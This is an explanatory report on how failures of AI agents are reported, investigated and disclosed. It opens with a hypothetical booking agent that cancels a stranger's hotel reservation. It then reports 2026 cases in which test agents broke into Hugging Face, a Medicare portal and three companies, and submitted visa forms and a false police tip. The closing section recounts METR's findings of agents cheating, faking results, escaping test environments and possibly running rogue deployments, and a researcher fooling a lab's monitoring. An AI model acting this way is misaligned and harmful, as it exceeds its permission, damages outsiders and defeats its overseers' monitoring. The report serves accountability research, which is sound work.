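# Holding providers of AI agents accountable: how information about failures is reported, investigated and shared

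## AI agents, their providers and the meaning of accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as web browsers, program code or online accounts, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers, fill in forms and buy things. When an agent does damage, the company behind it usually holds most of the evidence, including the instructions the agent received, the steps it took and the results of tests before release. Outsiders need access to this evidence to judge the company or prevent similar failures elsewhere. Routes to it can include legal reporting duties, voluntary disclosure, user complaints, warnings from employees and independent investigations. Aviation and medicine have run reporting systems for decades. The equivalents for AI agents are new, and it is unclear which parts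 of the older systems will carry over.

### A travel booking and the parties behind it

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four tests instead of a single definition. A product had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps (in practice, at least three autonomous tool calls), change things in the world as well as converse, and handle loosely worded instructions.

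Seven of the 30 products advertise tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking, so a travel booking is a fair example. Suppose a travel agency puts an agent on its website, and a customer asks it for a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a particular hotel. The agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. An AI model does the planning. Software around the model turns its text into searches, clicks and payments, and returns the results to the model.

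The agent finds a flight, but the hotel is full. The hotel has given the agency's account more permissions than the agency needs, including permission to cancel other guests' bookings. The agent cancels one, takes the freed room and confirms the trip to the customer. That evening, the guest whose booking the agent cancelled arrives at the hotel and has nowhere to sleep.

Six parties have some part in this, and each holds a different piece of the evidence.

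| Party | In the example | What it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose model does the planning | Training and test results; often the text that went into and came out of the model |
| Builder of the surrounding software | The firm that connects the model to its tools | Standing instructions, approval settings, the sequence of tool calls |
| Tool owner | The hotel, with its reservation system | The time of the cancellation and the account behind it |
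| Deployer | The travel agency | The permissions it gave the agent; customer complaints |
| User | The traveller | The request, and whatever appeared on the screen |
| Injured third party | The guest without a room | The harm itself |

A provider is a company that develops an agent or its underlying model and offers it or runs it, so both the AI company and the software firm are providers here. A deployer is an organisation that puts a provider's agent to work for its own purposes. (Usage varies: *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of agents in software development, calls the vendor's customer the "user", where the European Union's AI Act has "deployer".)

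The same company often fills several of these roles. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot's Breeze product, which lets businesses set up their own agents, relies on OpenAI's models and leaves part of the design to the customer. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully control or see what the other contributes.

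Formal responsibility tends to fall on those with less access to the evidence. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared the terms of nine providers and found that all of them make users responsible for the correctness of the output, though users may receive rights in it. That is reasonable for a tool whose work a person checks line by line, but much less so for an agent that carries out long tasks alone. According to practitioners' accounts in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators also look to the deployer before the model vendor, although deployers find it hard to have a person monitor every agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which also uses the example of a holiday booking, compares the user to someone who delegates authority to a human representative, except that the developer's standing instructions also apply to every request. The travel agency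 in Lisbon could be held responsible for a cancellation that it cannot investigate.

### Accountability, transparency and liability

Companies and governments use the word "accountability" freely. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and proposed a stricter definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body that hears the actor's account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these elements does not meet his definition. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation.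 A provider's promise to "be accountable" refers only to the virtue until somebody can hold the provider to it.

Suppose the AI company in the booking example publishes a blog post about the cancelled room. This makes the company more transparent, but it chooses which facts to include, nobody is entitled to ask follow-up questions, and it faces no consequences for a poor explanation. As Bovens argues, transparency gives a forum information to scrutinise but doesn't guarantee that any forum will do so. An account differs from mere information because consequences are possible, even if nobody ever imposes them.

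The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts a journalist as a possible forum and damaging publicity as a possible sanction. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman or audit office can expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. An investigator with no power to fine can therefore be part of an accountability arrangement, provided that someone with power acts on the findings.

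Bovens had in mind public bodies, above all those of the European Union, which courts, auditors and parliaments can question. His definition applies to companies well enough, but companies may lack such forums. A provider of AI agents can have a full explanation to give and no body whose job is to hear it, so assessing its accountability includes checking whether a forum exists.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It overlaps with accountability, since courts are among the forums Bovens lists, but a claim for compensation normally needs harm and a claimant, and it can end without any explanation. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that product manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep defects from the public. Courts also need evidence to decide a claim. *Acting with AI*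 (2026) proposes a standard for injury claims over the conduct of agents that would require whichever company controls the logging to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals.

### From flaw to harm

Harm usually comes at the end of a sequence, which Wei and Heim divide into four stages. A hazard is a condition or capability in a system that enables it to cause harm. It becomes a hazardous situation once the system is in an environment where the harm could occur. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did.

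In the booking example, the hazard is the agent's tendency to treat other people's reservations as obstacles, which a tester could find before release. The hazardous situation begins when the agency connects the agent to the hotel's overly permissive account, and it might last for months without any visible sign. The guest loses the room unless a clerk notices the strange cancellation and restores the booking before the guest arrives, in which case the hotel has had a near miss.

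The common name for the two earlier stages is "flaw", meaning a condition in a system that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. The distinction between flaws and events matters in practice because different people find them. Testers and researchers can discover a flaw by probing the system, whereas the evidence of an event is with the people who were operating, using or near the agent when it happened.

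Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

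So the cancellation that the clerk caught is an incident to Wei and Heim and a hazard to the OECD, while Wei and Heim do not use "hazard" to refer to an event. Two organisations using these different definitions could both correctly count incidents over the same week and publish different totals. The guest's lost night might not fit the OECD's list unless a hotel reservation counts as property. The wider sense of "incident" is more useful for reporting, because a near miss can reveal the same flaw as an accident before anyone gets hurt. "Incident" below therefore includes near misses, except where a law defines the word more narrowly.

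### The path of information, and its two purposes

The cancelled room will change nothing unless people share information about it. There must first be a record, such as an activity log of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. Somebody then has to report the failure to a recipient who can understand the report and compare it with others. Investigators have to establish why the agent acted as it did. Other companies whose agents or booking systems have the same weakness have to learn about the findings, and the provider has to face some consequence, such as an order to repair the product, a payment or a fine.

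Information about a failure can be lost at any step. If the hotel puts the cancellation down to a clerk's mistake and finds the guest another room, the failure is never reported, even though three companies hold good logs of it.

Investigation needs the most detailed evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups: system factors, which come from training and design; contextual factors, which come from the task, the tools and the information around the agent; and cognitive errors, which are failures in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. Any of these could explain the lost room. Training may have rewarded completed bookings regardless of method, the hotel's permissions may have been the main problem, or the agent may have misread "get me a room there" as an order to make one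 available. The AI company would have to fix the training and the hotel would have to fix the permissions, but front desk staff would see the same result in both cases. Investigators would need the activity log, documentation of the system and details of the tools to tell which was the cause. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases usually lack sensitive items such as an agent's reasoning text or browser history.

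People set up reporting systems to learn from failures, so that the reporter and others can prevent the next one, and to hold someone responsible for the last one through corrective orders or penalties. These purposes can conflict, because a company or employee who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim found that systems built to serve both are rare. Bovens is more hopeful about combining them and treats learning as one purpose of accountability, because the prospect of sanctions motivates officials to look for better ways of working, and holding them to account in public teaches others in the same position.

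### Why agents make the problem harder

A chatbot's mistakes mostly do damage through a person. In an example from Staufer and colleagues, a human user takes malicious code from a chatbot and deploys it, while an agent can hack a website directly. The chatbot's user is also a witness who has read the answer and can save it or complain about it. With an agent, there is often no such witness. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, carried on without such stops once a task had begun. Even when users must approve a step, they may not see what the agent did before it. At checkout, the traveller bound for Lisbon would see a price and two dates, but no trace of the cancellation several steps earlier.

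Longer sequences of actions make this worse because each pass through the loop builds on the outcome of the one before. An investigator who sees only the final booking or cancellation can learn little about what went wrong. Investigators need the whole sequence, but only 10 of the 30 products in the Index offered detailed traces of their actions together with the visible reasoning.

An agent's failures can also harm people who do not use it. The guest without a room never accepted the provider's terms, has no account through which to complain, and may not know that software was involved. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. A victim who does not know this will probably report a human error or not report anything.

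When several companies contribute to a single action, outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens described this difficulty in large public organisations as the problem of many hands. One answer is to hold the organisation to account as a whole and let it sort out the blame internally, but this fails when the contributors belong to different companies. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies of agents' misbehaviour, discusses who is at fault when an agent carries out a request that it should have refused. Those who may be at fault include the developers of the surrounding software, who gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and the model provider, whose training left the agent open to that kind of escalation.

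Accountability is even less clear when agents deal with other agents. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that arise between agents, beyond any single organisation's controls. If the hotel had its own agent, and that agent approved the cancellation, each company's log would record half of the exchange, and each half might look reasonable.

Providers run some agents only internally, and others internally before release. Staufer and colleagues, whose survey covered only public products, describe the systems inside leading AI companies as much more opaque. Wei and Heim point out that a model can injure a company's employee even before release, during training or testing. When an agent is used internally, the provider is its developer, deployer and user at once. There is no customer to complain and no business partner with a matching log, so only people who work for the provider can report a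 failure, unless the agent's actions reach someone else's systems.

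## How the agent failures of 2026 came to light

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents in training or testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had sent forms to real authorities.

Six of these cases became widely known. Four dates matter in each: when the event happened, when the provider detected it, when the people affected learned of it, and when the public did. They don't always come in that order. For example, the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, before the company responsible for the attack did.

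### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a blog post of 16 July, was the first public report of the attack. Earlier that week, the company's own monitoring had detected an intrusion into part of its production systems. The company believed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire intrusion, but did not know which model was involved. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

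The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a timeline that OpenAI presented at a security conference, gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nobody had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face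 had already cancelled two of them during its own response to the break-in, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert did come from inside OpenAI, but the activity was linked to Hugging Face when the two companies compared records.

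On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged odd activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents got onto the public internet. OpenAI concedes in the report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. These missed warnings look like a worse failure than the delay in telling Hugging Face, which was very short once OpenAI understood what had happened.

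The length of the whole delay depends on when the incident began, and the sources date different events. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) traces related activity inside OpenAI back to May. OpenAI starts its account of the incident itself on 8 July, when the agents got online. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, the times of the earliest and latest actions its investigators could recover. Hugging Face had to correct the duration after publishing it, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes. By OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face's production systems were compromised from 11 to 13 July. The most useful starting point for measuring the delay is 11 July, because from then on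 there was a victim to tell. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, counts ten days from that date, while OpenAI's own dates make it nine.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI printed in its notice. He added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Other victims are harder to trace. OpenAI wrote in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would "continue to notify service owners directly" but gave no dates for those notifications.

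*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose any of this. Written in July, it lists basic facts that the public still lacked, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, how quickly it had alerted those affected and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Until the August report, which largely answered these questions, outsiders had only OpenAI's summary and whatever Hugging Face could reconstruct.

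### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its older training and test runs and found a breach nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian eastern time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why many accounts give that date. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No one told Australia for another four weeks, during which OpenAI published its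 technical report about Hugging Face, on 26 August.

OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, after a weekend. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian and others, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

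Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public by 24 September and complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). He raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The government's own handling accounts for about two of the fourteen weeks between the breach and the announcement. Some of that time was spent checking whether the email was right, but most of the public servants who needed to know could have heard sooner if OpenAI had contacted someone senior. OpenAI had opportunities to do so. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman in early September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned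 the breach, according to Bot Mutiny.

OpenAI apologised and said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The explanation is harder to accept because the email was only five paragraphs long. OpenAI had also acted faster with Hugging Face, telling the company on the day it made the connection and publishing preliminary findings the next day. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas Australia didn't know that anything had happened.

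### One testing firm and four AI companies

Providers also hire outside firms to test their models. In May, one of these firms, Irregular, ran a hacking exercise in which Google's Gemini had to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies and, according to Google, stopped each time.

Google learned of the Gemini intrusions from Irregular, which told "relevant labs" in late July, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The spokesperson attributed the intrusions to the same security issues in Irregular's testing that had led to incidents with other companies' models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all heard about the issue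 and then disclosed separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. Google confirmed its part on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

Google had not thought the intrusions required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge, reports that Google's reason was that it regarded the episode as "mistaken identity" and not as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering.

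This is a reason not to publish an alignment study, but a weak reason to say nothing in public about three break-ins, because the companies had an intruder in their systems regardless of what the model thought the companies were. Adkins also said that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but did not say when. The press accounts do not name the companies, so the companies' view of the delay is also missing.

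Anthropic's case is similar but has fewer public dates. In July the company reviewed its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had reached outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged such intrusions in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta describe Anthropic's published report on its incidents as comprehensive. Anthropic's review and Irregular's notice both came in July, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the discovery.

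### Visa applications and a murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on several other unintended actions by its models. Two of them involved forms on government websites.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. The State Department replied that it had processed none of them and that its systems had not been compromised. Either nobody at Anthropic noticed the May application,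 or someone did and the 19 in August were still filed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the other form, to the Philadelphia police, on 18 July. It had been told to make up example tasks and carry them out on random web pages, and one of those pages was about an unsolved homicide. In its invented tip, the model claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched a description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

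Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The department had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it, but its reply was angry. It called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded the company that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, because the company had not looked for it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

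### The dates compared

A dash means none of the accounts above gives the date. "Detected" is the date the provider knew, or heard from its testing firm, that its agent had affected an outsider.

| Case | Event | Detected | Affected party told | Public | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days | Same day |
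| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | – | July | – | Between late July and 26 August | – | – |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | – | 18 September | 2–3 months | – |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | – | – | 9 October | – | – |
| Anthropic, false tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | About 10 weeks | Under 3 weeks |

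Only three of the six rows give the date when the affected people were notified. That date matters most to them because they cannot fix the vulnerability or check what else the agent accessed or changed until they know about the failure. Google said it made the companies aware but not how or when, so it could have been by phone in July or by email in September.

Public criticism has mostly concerned how long companies knew about failures without reporting them. But in the three cases with complete dates, the delay before detection was longer than the delay in reporting. Even if OpenAI had notified the Australian government on 12 August, the breach would have been almost eight weeks old. A reporting deadline that runs from when a provider discovers a failure would not have shortened that period, and it could give providers a reason to look less hard for failures.

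### Who noticed, and what they would have missed

Hugging Face's monitoring was the fastest route to discovery. It also produced evidence that OpenAI did not control, including a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, so an independent account of the attack existed before OpenAI knew it was involved. But Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team and AI tools to analyse the log, whereas Services Australia did not know about the breach of its portal until OpenAI emailed it. The Philadelphia police flagged the false tip as spam, which protected the investigation, but a spam filter does not identify which company's software wrote a message. Victims can usually see only that something odd has happened. Even Hugging Face, which noticed the attack within days, could not tell whose agents were responsible without OpenAI.

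A provider can search its logs for failures that no victim noticed. In both the Medicare breach and the false tip, the provider discovered the failure weeks later. Such a search can cover an enormous number of runs, but it finds only what the company recorded and thought to look for. OpenAI started its search because of Hugging Face, so the Medicare breach might still be unknown if Hugging Face's monitoring had been worse. A company that finds a failure this way is the only one that knows about it, and can take as long as it likes to tell anyone.

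Live monitoring by the provider ought to be faster than either. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the weakness was partly in how people interpreted the alerts. Responders treated the first alert as a feature of a test that could continue.

Outside evaluators such as Irregular can spot problems that several providers share. Irregular knew that four companies had the same problem, whereas each company alone might have taken its incident for a one-off. But evaluators see only the tests they run, and in this case Irregular's own set-up was at fault, which gave it a motive to keep quiet. The AI companies were also its clients, and after Irregular told them in late July, each informed the public on its own schedule.

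A government evaluator would at least not depend on the providers for its income. The UK government's AI Security Institute had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's notice of 21 July cites its finding that such models can sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. The assessment was a useful warning about the model's capabilities, but it could not have revealed what the model was doing in OpenAI's own tests. The agent activity at Hugging Face came mainly from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an evaluator that sees models shortly before release would have missed it.

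Unlike all of these, the Wall Street Journal's question to Google revealed to the public a failure that the company had known about for seven weeks. Journalists are good at exposing such failures, but they depend on someone inside or near the company who is willing to talk, and they cannot ask about a failure that nobody has detected. The question brought the failure to light in September partly because four AI companies and a testing firm already knew about it.

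### Six cases and an unknown total

These cases cannot be read as a rate, such as six failures in half a year, because they include only failures that somebody detected, somebody disclosed and newspapers found interesting. Nobody knows what share of all failures that is. For example, agents in testing could be submitting many malformed entries to companies' contact forms, but newspapers are more likely to report a false murder tip.

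Six is the number of news stories, and other ways of counting give different totals. Google's case covers three companies, and the visa case covers 20 applications. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that studied the Hugging Face attack, found about 700 agents taking part. OpenAI's notices mention a few accounts that agents accessed in other tests. Bot Mutiny writes that the Medicare agent reached four Australian government systems, and that Anthropic's October report also describes models exploiting flaws on outside servers.

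Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the runs in which a failure was possible. The only large figure available is OpenAI's "billions" of runs, which may include short exercises in which an agent had no way of reaching anyone else's systems. These should not count, and dividing the handful of known breaches by a total that includes them could make the rate look reassuringly low. For a meaningful rate, OpenAI would have to publish how many runs could have reached outsiders, how many failures of all sizes its search found, and how many known failures that search missed when tested.

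The dates do not show a trend either. Most of the disclosures came between July and October, but the events go back to May, and at least one came to light only because an earlier scandal led a company to review its logs again. An increase in disclosures can mean that there were more failures or just that companies searched more. Failures in the most recent months will also be undercounted. When a provider takes two months or more to notice a failure, one that happened in October may not be public until December or later. None of the six events happened after August, but this is only weak evidence that the failures stopped then.

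At a minimum, the cases show that agents from four or more competing companies have got into systems without permission, and that providers with large security teams have overlooked such events for weeks or months. The evidence about agents that customers use is much weaker, because all six cases come from training or testing, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards in the Hugging Face tests. Customers' agents may well behave better with those safeguards on, but they also work on far more accounts and systems, many of which belong to people much less able than Hugging Face to notice a problem.

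## What providers disclose by choice

Much of what the public knows about the failures of 2026 comes from accounts that AI companies chose to write. Companies can volunteer information by publishing it, by passing it privately to competitors or by warning the people their agents have affected. A company may be much better at one of these than at another. For example, OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack about two weeks before it told Australia about the Medicare breach.

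### System cards and the AI Agent Index

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model or product, describing what it can do, how the company tested it and what problems turned up. A risk report covers a company's models as a group and estimates how likely they are to cause serious harm. Unlike an account written after an incident, both are mostly about what could go wrong.

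The 2025 AI Agent Index shows how much of this material existed for agents at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that met their criteria for an agent, were available to ordinary users, and had either attracted wide public interest or come from a large or prominent company. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information about each product, using public documents and correspondence with the companies but running no tests of their own. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry. About a quarter replied, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

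Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reference to a published AI safety framework | 15 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
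| Results on benchmarks of capability | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |

The four products with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model may well have a system card, but that covers only part of the product, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the software that plans its steps. In the Lisbon example, the model could have done well in every test before release and still cancelled a stranger's booking once the travel agency connected it to the hotel's overly permissive account.

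Safety information was most often missing for agents that businesses set up for themselves, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, each had information in one field.

An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing, though the company may have run tests that it never published. The Index records whether a document exists, not whether its contents are any good, so a full entry doesn't prove safety. Its coverage ends on 31 December 2025, so it cannot show whether companies published more after the scandals of the summer. Comparing it with the 2024 edition doesn't show a trend, because that edition covered more systems in less depth and used different criteria.

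Companies have disclosed more about other people's misuse of their products than about their own failures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared company practices in late 2025. It listed eight reports from OpenAI since February 2024 on malicious uses of its products, such as covert influence campaigns, and two from Anthropic in 2025. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Companies have sometimes disclosed their own failures, as when OpenAI publicly explained why it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. But a company can much more easily publish a report of catching someone misusing its product than an account of its own agent breaking into a government website.

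### What outsiders can infer from silence

Twenty-five of 30 products have no published safety results, and a customer might reasonably assume the worst about all 25. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the economic argument for this assumption in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose three providers know of 2, 6 and 10 failures of their agents. Customers know the three numbers, but not which provider has which. Each provider can publish its number or keep quiet. Publishing takes no money or effort, and any provider that publishes a false number will be caught.

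If all three providers keep quiet, customers will assume that each has had the average of 6 failures. The provider with 2 failures then looks worse than it is, so it publishes its number. Customers now know that the two silent providers have 6 and 10 failures, but not which has which, so they assume 8 for each. This makes the provider with 6 look worse than it is, so it publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last provider has 10 failures, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. If the real market worked like this, nobody would need a law to make providers disclose their failures.

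In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye identified a weakness in the argument. It assumes customers know that every provider has the information. Suppose there are three more providers that have never searched their logs. Their agents fail just as often, 6 times on average, but they have no number to publish and cannot prove that they haven't looked. The providers that found 2 and 6 failures still publish. The silent group now consists of the provider that found 10 and the three that never searched, and customers cannot tell them apart. The average for this group is (10 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 7. Customers therefore expect 7 failures from the provider that found 10, which gives it a good reason to stay silent.

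How much a silent provider gains depends on how many of its competitors have searched for failures. In the example, half of the providers had. If three quarters had, customers would assume that a silent provider had 8 failures, and if nine in ten had, they would assume 9. Silence is as damaging as Grossman and Milgrom predicted only when customers know that every provider has searched.

This fits the Medicare case well. Before July 2026, outsiders had little reason to think that OpenAI had searched its old test runs for break-ins, so they could infer nothing from its silence about them. Since then, it has become much more reasonable to expect the large AI companies to do such searches, so a company that says nothing should get less benefit of the doubt.

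A company can also announce that it has checked for incidents. In an August post about its security, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and runs many agents in its own tests, wrote that it had done an initial scan of its evaluations and had no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties. The post also disclosed two occasions earlier in the year when attackers had targeted METR itself, although METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. In one case, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's servers. METR counted both as near misses.

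Another reason for a provider to stay silent is that disclosure itself can harm it, an effect that Robert Verrecchia, also an accounting researcher, analysed in 1983. Suppose that publishing does each of the three providers that have all searched as much damage as three extra failures, perhaps because competitors learn something useful. The provider with 2 failures still publishes. The provider with 6 would end up as badly off as if it had 9, while customers will assume only 8 if it says nothing, so it stays silent, as does the provider with 10.

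The assumption that nobody can publish a false number is also doubtful for AI agents. A provider that knows of 10 failures could publish the 2 least embarrassing, and only someone with access to its logs would notice. Even accurate numbers are hard to compare, because a provider that searches harder finds more failures. Customers who chose providers by the lowest count would therefore reward those that search less carefully.

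### Evaluators with access

An outside evaluator with enough access could deal with some of these problems by confirming that a company has looked for failures and reported the worst ones. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was an ambitious attempt at this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored agents.

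METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, exceeded their instructions or deceived the people they worked for, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that some agents broke out of test environments or faked their results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on the steps it took to avoid detection.

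The total of 44 is not a failure rate, because it combines three very different sources, one of which depended on what the companies chose to tell METR. The companies' private reports are the most valuable of the three because outsiders could not have found those incidents in any system card.

METR also judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher's planning notes almost immediately if they had been able to read them.

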